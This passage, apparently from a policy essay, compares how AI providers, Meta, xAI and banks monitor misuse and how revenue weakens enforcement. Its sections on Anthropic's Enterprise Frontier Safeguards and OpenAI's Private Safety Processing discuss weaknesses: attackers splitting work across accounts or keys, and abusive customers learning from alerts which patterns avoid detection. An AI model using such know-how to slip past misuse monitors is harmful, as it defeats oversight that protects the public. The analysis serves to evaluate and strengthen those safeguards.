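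Ordinary consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Companies with ZDR contracts could turn retention on, or stay with older models and keep ZDR. Anthropic limited the rule to its more capable models on the grounds that they create more risk in the wrong hands. That is sensible, but it left a large gap in coverage, because the cyberattack cases in Anthropic's September misuse report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which the rule covered.

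Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, Reuters reported on June 10, citing The Verge. The company feared that a rival might see flagged material, including customer data, during an investigation, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Microsoft meanwhile offered the model to its own customers through GitHub Copilot and its Foundry cloud service, the Free Press Journal noted. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, left Fable 5 off by default for business plans, so an administrator had to switch it on and accept the retention terms (GitHub, 2026).

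The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Nobody has published how many customers stayed away or how much revenue they would have brought. Early sales would be a poor guide to either, because GitHub had to suspend Fable 5 on June 12 for reasons unrelated to retention.

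### September and November

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that required retention would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. On August 19, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models, and previewed a system for detecting misuse across requests without letting its staff read them. News of a change at Anthropic leaked the next day.

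On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in the meantime. Anthropic said in the same announcement that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient". Yet the customers on interim ZDR used Anthropic's strongest public models under roughly that arrangement for nearly twelve weeks.

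A public beta of EFS followed in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*; Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It works for customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. The 30-day requirement remains in force for the newest models too, including Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. To use those models, a customer must now accept retention, use EFS or get Anthropic's express permission to go without. Anthropic decides who qualifies for EFS, and submitting the request form on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page doesn't guarantee access.

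### How the new design works

The customer's prompts and Claude's responses go into storage that the customer controls and can encrypt with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or evidence that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the alert and looks up the conversations in its own records.

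No person at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. There may be exceptions, since a group that represents large banks refers in the September announcement to agreed rules on "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". The software still has to read the conversations, and Anthropic has explained little about how it does this without exposing them. It is also unclear how much Anthropic learns when the software raises an alert. The announcement describes alerts going to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic.

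Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers, and also has to pay people to read the alerts. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Human review is one of the costs that discourage a provider from lowering its detection threshold. Moving that cost to the customer could make Anthropic more willing to raise alerts, though customers who get too many false ones will complain or stop reading them.

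OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, differs in that the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't read the content even after an alert, but the customer can choose to share it when appealing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, even under zero data retention. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned a wider rollout from September.

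### Who monitors a model sold through a cloud

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who buy Claude through cloud marketplaces. Depending on which version they buy, the cloud company may monitor their use instead of Anthropic. Anthropic handles the data on Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS, and one of two Google Cloud versions. On Amazon Bedrock and the other Google Cloud version, which Google manages, retained conversations stay with Amazon or Google.

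AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocks requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 unless the customer has agreed to have data stored for up to 30 days and possibly reviewed by Amazon staff. Amazon reviews content because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but it doesn't share the content with Anthropic. Anthropic still decides which Bedrock customers may have zero data retention (ZDR). Under EFS, Amazon and Google run the safeguards on these services themselves.

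| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read flagged ones | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ZDR contract with Anthropic | Not stored, with exceptions for law and misuse | Usually nobody but the customer | Anthropic keeps classifier results |
| 30-day rule, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic's systems | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| 30-day rule on Bedrock | Amazon's systems | Amazon reviewers | Amazon |
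| EFS | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's with the customer's keys | The customer | The customer, with category and severity to OpenAI |

Anthropic knows the most about how people abuse Claude, but on Bedrock, Amazon holds the evidence and also earns money from the customer. An attacker who splits a job between a Bedrock account and an Anthropic account leaves each company with only part of the evidence. The companies could still catch the attacker by exchanging account details or other signals, but neither can compare the text from both accounts.

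### Three kinds of abuser

EFS looks strongest against stolen credentials. If a thief uses a bank's API key to write malware, the bank is a victim and has a strong reason to read the alert. It also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the engineer who owns the key was on holiday. But if the alert goes unread over a long weekend, the thief keeps working, and most of the damage may fall on people who have nothing to do with the bank. A thief with keys from ten companies could also give each account a small part of the job. Anthropic says that EFS protects against attacks across many accounts, but it doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software can compare data that ten customers hold under different keys.

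A rogue employee is a harder case. Companies already watch for staff who steal data, and the bank would want to know if a trader was using Claude to break into its systems. It would have less reason to care if he was attacking somebody else. The bank might dismiss him quietly to avoid embarrassment, and neither the victim nor Anthropic would hear of it. It might do even less if he was spying on a competitor and the bank profited. Under the June rule, a reviewer with no stake in the trader's career could have read the flagged conversations.

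The design is weakest when the customer is itself the abuser, because the alert then goes to the culprit. A dishonest customer could ignore the alert and also learn from it which patterns to avoid. An American bank, by contrast, must keep its suspicious activity reports secret from the customer. Anthropic's main protection is its choice of customers. A scam ring with a three-week-old website is unlikely to pass the eligibility check, and the screening of individual requests continues. But vetting won't stop a large, established company from doing something illegal after it has been approved. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI at least learns that something is wrong. Still, it would have to decide whether to suspend a valuable customer based on a label and a severity level, and the customer could refuse to show it anything more.

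Many people who misuse an AI model will be customers of a company that builds on the model rather than of its developer. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers built on models like Claude, welcomed EFS because "customer data and identities never leave our side". If one of Cognition's clients uses the product to attack a company, the alert goes to Cognition, which also earns fees from that client. In that case EFS passes Anthropic's conflict of interest to a smaller company, which may depend more on a single client and have fewer investigators.

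### Retreat or improvement

Nobody has published a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a count of Safety Cases for EFS. The DeepLearning.AI comparison noted in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released an independent audit of its design. EFS also makes its accuracy harder to measure, because Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations that raised no alert. Anthropic doesn't train its classifiers on the data either, so the system can't learn directly from its mistakes. A customer could test how well EFS detects misuse by letting outside reviewers in, or by planting fake attacks in its own traffic and checking whether the software flags them.

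The case for calling EFS a retreat rests mostly on timing. Anthropic said in August that retention was essential. Within three weeks, with a competitor promising ZDR and a share sale approaching, it waived the requirement for eligible business customers before the replacement existed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* also connects the change to the planned share sale and to Anthropic's dependence on business revenue.

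A company that cared only about sales could have just restored plain ZDR. EFS instead adds monitoring across requests for customers who had none before June, some of whom would never have accepted the June rule. If a hospital is choosing between EFS and an older model under plain ZDR, EFS will probably catch more misuse. The reviewers also understand the hospital's work, so they should clear false alarms faster than an outsider could.

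Commercial pressure almost certainly caused the change, but the new arrangement still handles theft and most rogue employees better than the ZDR contracts of May 2026 did. Unlike the June rule, it doesn't let Anthropic see for itself when the customer is the one misusing the model, and no public evidence shows how many such customers there are. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, who have less bargaining power than a bank, though few of them have a security team that could receive alerts.

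## Revenue limits on enforcement at Meta and paid access at xAI

The case that revenue shaped Anthropic's retention policy rests mostly on timing, whereas managers at Meta wrote down much of their reasoning. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and had $164.5 billion in revenue in 2024, almost all of it from advertising. In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about scam ads, written over four years by Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes publish its full text.

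Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the papers "present a selective view that distorts Meta’s approach to fraud and scams". He said that Meta fights scams aggressively because neither its users nor honest advertisers want them, that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Stone mostly disputed what the papers meant and didn't deny that they were genuine, though Reuters did choose what to quote.

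### The 10% estimate

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads earned Meta $7 billion a year. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had since found that the true figure was lower, but he wouldn't give it. He also said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and then went ahead with that spending.

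Meta's figure is similar to Anthropic's 5% to 7%, but it is an estimate of all the revenue Meta was earning from rule-breaking, including from ads it hadn't acted on. Anthropic counted only revenue from customers it had already caught.

A company needs such an estimate to know how much it is missing, so making one doesn't weaken detection. The problem is the targets that Meta's executives then set for this income: 7.3% of revenue by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Managers worried that a sudden drop would upset business projections. Spreading the cut over three years delays enforcement however good the detection tools are, and 5.8% of 2024's revenue would still be $9.5 billion.

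### Certainty of 95%

Meta banned advertisers only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Its systems had already flagged many of the accounts behind the scams, so this threshold weakened enforcement more than detection.

A little algebra shows how cautious 95% is. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place, and C the harm from banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm when

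pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H)

For the right-hand side to equal 95%, C has to be 19 times H. A shop that loses its ads by mistake may lose a season's sales, but it can appeal. A single investment scam can empty many bank accounts, so the shop's loss is unlikely to be 19 times as large as the scam's harm in a typical case. The threshold would be easier to defend if suspicious advertisers below it faced a milder check, such as proof of identity.

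### Higher prices for suspects

Under a 2024 policy, instead of banning likely fraudsters who fell below its ban threshold, Meta made them pay more to win the automatic auctions for ad space. Staff called this surcharge a "penalty bid". It replaced the investigation that might otherwise come between an alert and a ban, and it kept enforcement costs low.

Suppose a 50% surcharge leads suspicious advertisers to buy 40% fewer ads. Users would see 40% fewer of their ads, but Meta's revenue from those advertisers would fall by only 10%, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Those results match the pattern in the example, and the surcharge probably did protect some people from scams.

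The surcharge also drives out the least profitable scams first, because the most lucrative ones can afford it. An honest new business that looks odd has to pay it too, and Meta keeps the money in both cases. If the surcharge went to a fund for victims instead, Meta's income from suspects in the example would fall by 40%, and Meta would have no financial reason to prefer a surcharge to a ban that removed the same number of ads.

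Charging an advertiser more makes even less sense once the company knows that the advertiser is breaking its rules. Meta found in 2024 that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta raised Beijing Tengze's prices and kept its business, though it told Reuters that it later cut ties. Three ad agencies that resell access to Meta also charged a Reuters reporter a slightly higher commission when he told them he meant to run banned ads.

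### The 0.15% limit

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

The revenue limit covered honest ads that the team blocked by mistake as well as scams. Each mistake therefore left less room to block scams, which gave the team a reason to act only when it was nearly sure an ad was fraudulent. The limit weakened enforcement after an alert, and it would have weakened it most when detection was working well.

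If rule-breaking ads earned 10% of revenue, they brought in about $9 billion in those six months, and the $135 million limit is 1.5% of that. Meta could probably have removed more than 1.5% of these ads within the limit, because when it removes an ad from an auction, the next-highest bidder takes the space. If that bidder pays 90% of what the scammer would have paid, Meta loses ten cents for each dollar of scam ads it removes, so it could remove $1.35 billion of them before losing $135 million.

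Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support this. To cut the share of revenue from rule-breaking ads from 10.1% to 7.3% in a year, Meta had to remove ads worth 2.8% of revenue, nearly 19 times the limit. A strict cap would have allowed this only if other bidders replaced almost all of the lost income. Still, the manager's words show that the team treated the number as a constraint. Employees who expect to have to justify exceeding a soft limit will often stay under it. The bank U.S. Bancorp also capped its controls, but it based its limit on alerts on staff size rather than lost income.

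### Strikes for large accounts

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. These thresholds delayed or prevented bans even after Meta had repeatedly detected violations.

Ad volume partly excuses this leniency, because large advertisers collect more strikes even if they break the rules no more often than anyone else. An account with 500 strikes on 100,000 ads has a violation rate of 0.5%. But a company could treat large and small advertisers alike by limiting the violation rate instead of the number of strikes. The category's name also suggests that these advertisers received leniency because of their spending, as the incentives in the previous sections would predict. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

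### The team for China

Chinese companies can't advertise on Facebook at home, but they spent $18.4 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people abroad. Meta calculated that 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It created a special team that cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

Then Meta asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), according to a document from late 2024. Meta later disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the share had climbed back to 16%. The pause weakened detection by removing the investigators, and lifting the freeze weakened the checks on who could sell access.

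Banned ads fell by half while the team worked and rose again after it stopped, which is the closest thing in the papers to an experiment. Scams were growing everywhere, so the pause may not explain all of the rise, but Meta clearly had methods that worked and gave some of them up.

Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg didn't order its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. Stone also said that Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, and had frozen new agencies again in late 2024 after finding high rates of misconduct among them.

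In May 2025, after staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, one Meta employee asked whether the company would punish the large partner agencies that handled more than 75% of the spending. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta leaves these agencies' ads running after an alert until a person has reviewed them. The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

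### Fines against income

Meta's staff also estimated what scam ads might cost the company and what it would cost to stop them.

| Item | Meta's internal estimate |
|---|---|
| Income from scam ads with "higher legal risk" | $3.5 billion every six months |
| Penalties for scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Verifying all advertisers' identities | About $2 billion |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion on 2024 revenue |
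| Possible European and British laws making Meta liable for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

A document from November 2024 concluded that the income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". A $1 billion penalty would be about 14 cents per dollar of one year of that income, and less if the penalty covered several years. In the earlier formula, this makes ℓ, the cost to the company of each dollar of misuse it leaves alone, very low.

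In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate enforcement on countries where they feared regulators would act soon, so a user's protection depended partly on her government. According to the November document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Taiwan threatened Meta with a larger penalty of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and Meta then verified its advertisers. The Taiwanese government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it had also built its own system to scan for them. In Meta's tests, verification alone produced an immediate reduction of up to 29% in the markets that required it. Much of the benefit came at the expense of other countries, where Meta's software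 showed the blocked ads more often and recovered much of the revenue. Staff acknowledged that the harm moved to those countries as well.

In Japan, Meta found a cheaper way to satisfy regulators. Officials judged its progress by searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads. Staff ran the searches that officials were likely to use and deleted the scams that came up, to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. The deletions protected people from those particular ads, but they also made the ads that officials were likely to find unrepresentative of the rest.

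### Lawsuits and the European finding

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. Three users who blame Facebook and Instagram ads for their losses to crypto schemes also sued, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. It accuses Meta of deceptive trade practices and of helping to create the ads through its design and targeting tools, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. The Reuters reporter's test gives some support to the claim about design. When he submitted an ad promising 10% a week, Meta's software offered him a version that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

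*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded". Stone said Meta had removed 159 million scam ads and introduced new measures in the past year, including wider advertiser verification and alerts about suspicious friend requests.

The European Union could impose a much larger penalty. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them. The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and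 can still reply before any decision, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

A fine could reach 6% of worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion on 2025 sales. That is more than a year of income from the riskiest scam ads and at least twelve times the penalties Meta expected in 2024. Penalties in American courts have also grown. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data, according to Horwitz and Paul. If Meta's staff repeated the 2024 comparison today, they could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

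### Grok's images of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok also answers posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk's company SpaceX has since bought xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, Grok began to offer image generation and editing to all users, according to Virginia's lawsuit against the company, which Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. Users uploaded photographs of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to undress them. Some of the pictures showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

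In January 2026, amid temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and new investigations elsewhere, the company limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable" without ending the abuse. It also alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that X misled the public about its new safeguards. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the service.

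xAI says it tightened its protections promptly, acts against abusive accounts and notifies the police. In July it also sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, while other plaintiffs were blaming the company itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

Virginia and Oregon filed their suits on November 23 under consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and the return of any profits. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by December 3. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week.

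The Paris prosecutor's office raised a more serious suspicion in March, when it told American authorities that someone may have orchestrated the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, Fortune (2026) reported. The suspicion is unproven, but if correct, it would make the scandal itself a source of gain.

### Greed or neglect

Some of Meta's failures can be explained without a revenue motive. In 2022 the company rated scam ads a "low severity" problem. It later laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and limited the safety staff's use of computing resources to free up capacity for virtual reality and AI. In 2023 users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Its goal was to reduce that to 75%. A company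 with other priorities could under-detect misuse on this scale even if it earned nothing from the scammers. Stone said that Meta has since greatly increased its staff working on scam ads.

By contrast, staff named lost revenue as the reason for both the 0.15% limit and the refusal to punish the Chinese agencies. The penalty bids fall somewhere in between, because they both reduced scams and protected income.

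The evidence that xAI neglected safety is much stronger than the evidence that it wanted money from abusers. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen, according to heise online's *Media report*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. Vergnolle compares that with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, or about 28 million for each member of a team of three. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children. X nevertheless left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports to the EU, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

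There are also signs of a commercial motive, but they concern growth. According to ForkLog's summary of the same investigation, Musk demanded a more popular chatbot after he left his government job in 2025, and introduced a target for "user activity seconds". The company advertised a "spicy mode", and Dodds reports in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that former employees blame the scandal on Musk's wish to dominate the market for lewd AI. If they are right, xAI wanted sexual content because it attracts users, and tolerated the resulting abuse. No document comparable to Meta's shows anyone at xAI calculating what the abusive images earned.

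xAI's motive for limiting the feature to paying users is unclear. Charging for it reduces the number of people who can abuse it, and a payment card makes them easier to trace. But a company that cared only about stopping the abuse could have blocked sexualized edits of real people for everyone, as Virginia says most major developers do. Like Meta with its penalty bids, xAI earned money from access it could have withdrawn. Its charge was less targeted, though, since it applied to every user of the feature, while Meta charged more only to advertisers it suspected.

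### From advertisements to prompts

A scam ad has to reach the public to work, so Meta can read it, follow the link and collect complaints. Outsiders can do much of the same, and Singapore's police once sent Meta 146 examples. Because the ads are so visible, Meta could estimate its revenue from those that broke its rules, and much of its internal argument was about whether to act on what it had found. Grok's pictures on X, which were harmful in themselves, were just as easy to see.

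Most misuse of a paid AI model is harder to recognize, as with the Chinese dating apps built on Claude. A provider can miss such a customer by funding too few investigators, without any employee writing that the revenue impact is too high. The Meta papers are therefore good evidence of how managers treat abusers they know about, but weaker evidence of how hard an AI company will look for unknown ones.

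Bans may also cost an AI company more than they cost Meta. Meta can sell a banned scammer's ad space to the next bidder, but an AI company can replace a banned customer this way only when computing capacity is short. On the other hand, Meta's software shows more scam ads to users who click on them, while a company that sells access to a model doesn't choose its customers' victims.

None of Meta's controls depends on advertising, however. An AI company could just as easily cap the revenue its enforcement team may lose in a quarter, or give its largest accounts extra strikes. Journalists and regulators would have a harder time noticing, because they can search Meta's ads but not the prompts customers send to an AI company.

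## How banks came to miss money laundering

Cases brought by bank examiners and prosecutors contain some of the fullest public accounts of how a company comes to overlook crime among its paying customers. Examiners and prosecutors can demand records of bank transfers, which journalists can't search, just as they can't search the prompts that customers send to an AI company. TD Bank froze its budget for detecting money laundering, the practice of passing criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses so that they look legitimate. U.S. Bancorp cut its alerts to the number its staff could review. Danske Bank let a branch in Estonia depend on its riskiest customers for income, and the money-transfer company MoneyGram let sales executives overrule its fraud department.

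A bank's monitoring software checks transactions against rules called scenarios, such as a large cash deposit followed by a quick withdrawal. A match raises an alert, and if an analyst finds the suspicion justified, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR).

### TD Bank's frozen budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate reports on large cash transactions and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering (AML) programme. Its executives expected every department to keep its spending flat from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024). TD spent less on AML in its American business in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%.

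The budget freeze covered the whole bank, so nobody at TD had to decide to protect the money it earned from launderers. But a flat budget does the most harm in a department whose work grows with the business, as anti-money-laundering work does when new customers and products bring new alerts. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports and enforces the law behind them, found in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that TD ended up "knowingly spending an order of magnitude less than its peers". TD neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond what it conceded in the guilty plea.

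The people in charge of anti-money-laundering (AML) had little reason to ask for more money. Both the global head and the officer responsible for the American programme listed working within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2019 the global head wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed roughly the same.

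From 2014 to late 2022, TD Bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software and removed at least nine. The software also excluded most check transactions and all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that carries ordinary electronic payments between American banks. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD left 92% of its transactions unmonitored. They were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Much of that was presumably wages and rent, so the figure is not an estimate of laundering. Prosecutors traced three criminal networks that moved about $670 million through the bank.

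Some controls existed but could hardly ever work. In 2020, TD added Zelle, a service for instant payments between individuals, to two existing monitoring rules, which raised an alert if a personal account received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD let individuals move only $10,000 through Zelle in any thirty days, so Zelle payments effectively never triggered an alert. The bank still told examiners that it was monitoring Zelle.

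In 2011, TD had also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but they stayed off for eleven years. A supposed jewelry business later deposited $122 million in cash in one account without triggering an automatic alert. One of the old scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts.

TD employees could see that money was being laundered through the bank. In October 2021, the technology chief of the anti-money-laundering department asked a colleague what "the bad guys" thought of the bank, and the colleague answered, "Easy target". Another employee explained one laundering scheme by joking about TD's advertising slogan, "we r the most convenient bank lol". When a branch employee saw Da Ying Sze's network buy over $1 million in bank checks with cash in one day, the employee asked, "How is that not money laundering", and a back-office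 colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Sze moved about $474 million through TD, much of it in cash, and gave staff more than $57,000 in gift cards.

Branch staff reported Sze's network, but too few people reviewed their reports. To reduce the backlog, managers let the reviewers tell branches to stop reporting a customer unless the behavior changed or lasted more than 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. The shortage of reviewers therefore led to fewer reports as well as slower responses.

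The same shortage caused under-enforcement. For much of the period, one person handled the thousands of account-closure requests received each year. Closing an account took nearly four months on average from 2018 to 2021, and in the meantime the customers moved another $5.16 billion. An AI company without enough staff to promptly close the accounts it had decided to ban would likewise keep collecting fees from them.

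TD Bank's penalties came to more than $3.09 billion after the agencies counted some payments towards one another's penalties, according to an article published by NYU. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) puts the criminal fine at $1,434.5 million. The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working AML programme, and prosecutors had never sought the maximum before, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. For the 3,591 days from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, the maximum is $1,795.5 million, which a 20% reduction for partial cooperation lowers to $1,436.4 million. The remaining difference is a credit of about $2 million, described in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, for bonuses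 that TD took back from its chief executive and others.

A daily fine makes delay expensive, and prosecutors don't have to work out what the bank earned from criminals. But the maximum is $182.5 million a year for any bank, even one that saves far more by neglecting its controls. The limit on TD's growth may hurt it more. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, barred TD from growing beyond its September 2024 size while the order lasts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

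### U.S. Bancorp and the alerts below the line

U.S. Bancorp, the parent of what was then the country's fifth-largest bank, based the number of money laundering alerts it generated on how many investigators it had. Its main scoring tool produced 1,500 alerts a month for review in 2004 and only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the company accepted as accurate. The bank also capped alerts from the six busiest of its 22 other monitoring rules. In 2012, it had 32 anti-money-laundering investigators and over $340 billion in assets. In June 2013, the software flagged wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers, some of whom it may have counted twice, and staff reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

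A cap on alerts works differently from a detection threshold. If a bank reviews every transaction that scores above 80 and suspicious activity doubles, alerts roughly double. If it reviews only the 500 highest-scoring transactions, the number of alerts stays the same and the score needed for review rises, so as more criminals use the bank, it stops reviewing some transactions that it would have reviewed before.

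U.S. Bancorp knew it was missing suspicious activity because it ran below-threshold tests from at least 2007. Investigators took a sample of cases that fell just short of triggering an alert, examined them as if they had triggered one, and counted how many deserved a suspicious activity report (SAR). If many did, the threshold was too high. By October 2009 they had tested 47 such cases and filed SARs on 17, or 36%. The officer who reported this to his boss miscalculated it as 26%. If the 47 were a random sample, the true rate among cases just below the threshold was probably between a quarter and a half.

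In later tests, over the year to November 2011, the rate was even higher, ranging from 30% to 80% across the four rules that the bank tested and averaging 50%, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts, and in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

The official minutes recorded a different reason, that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who gave this reason knew that in a small sample, fewer than half had done so. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason partly because he knew the OCC could ask to see the minutes. Below-threshold testing creates a record of what a company is missing, so a company that doesn't intend to act on the results is safer if it doesn't test.

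The bank later reviewed six months of transactions without the old restrictions. It generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 SARs, covering $719 million. Only about 9% of these alerts led to a SAR, compared with half in the earlier tests. This is partly because the review also covered other gaps, and partly because suspicious cases become rarer further below the threshold. A test just below the threshold can therefore show that a company should look further, but applying its rate to all unreviewed cases would greatly exaggerate what the company missed.

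The bank set the caps to save money, but in one case it was also reluctant to upset a customer. Scott Tucker ran an illegal lending business that charged interest of 700% or more, and he hid it behind companies that Native American tribes owned in name only. He was one of the bank's two largest customers in Kansas City, and his accounts brought in about a tenth of that market's $20 million to $30 million profit in 2011. When an anti-money-laundering analyst asked about some transactions in a related account, a branch employee wrote that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst closed the alert before anyone had explained the transactions.

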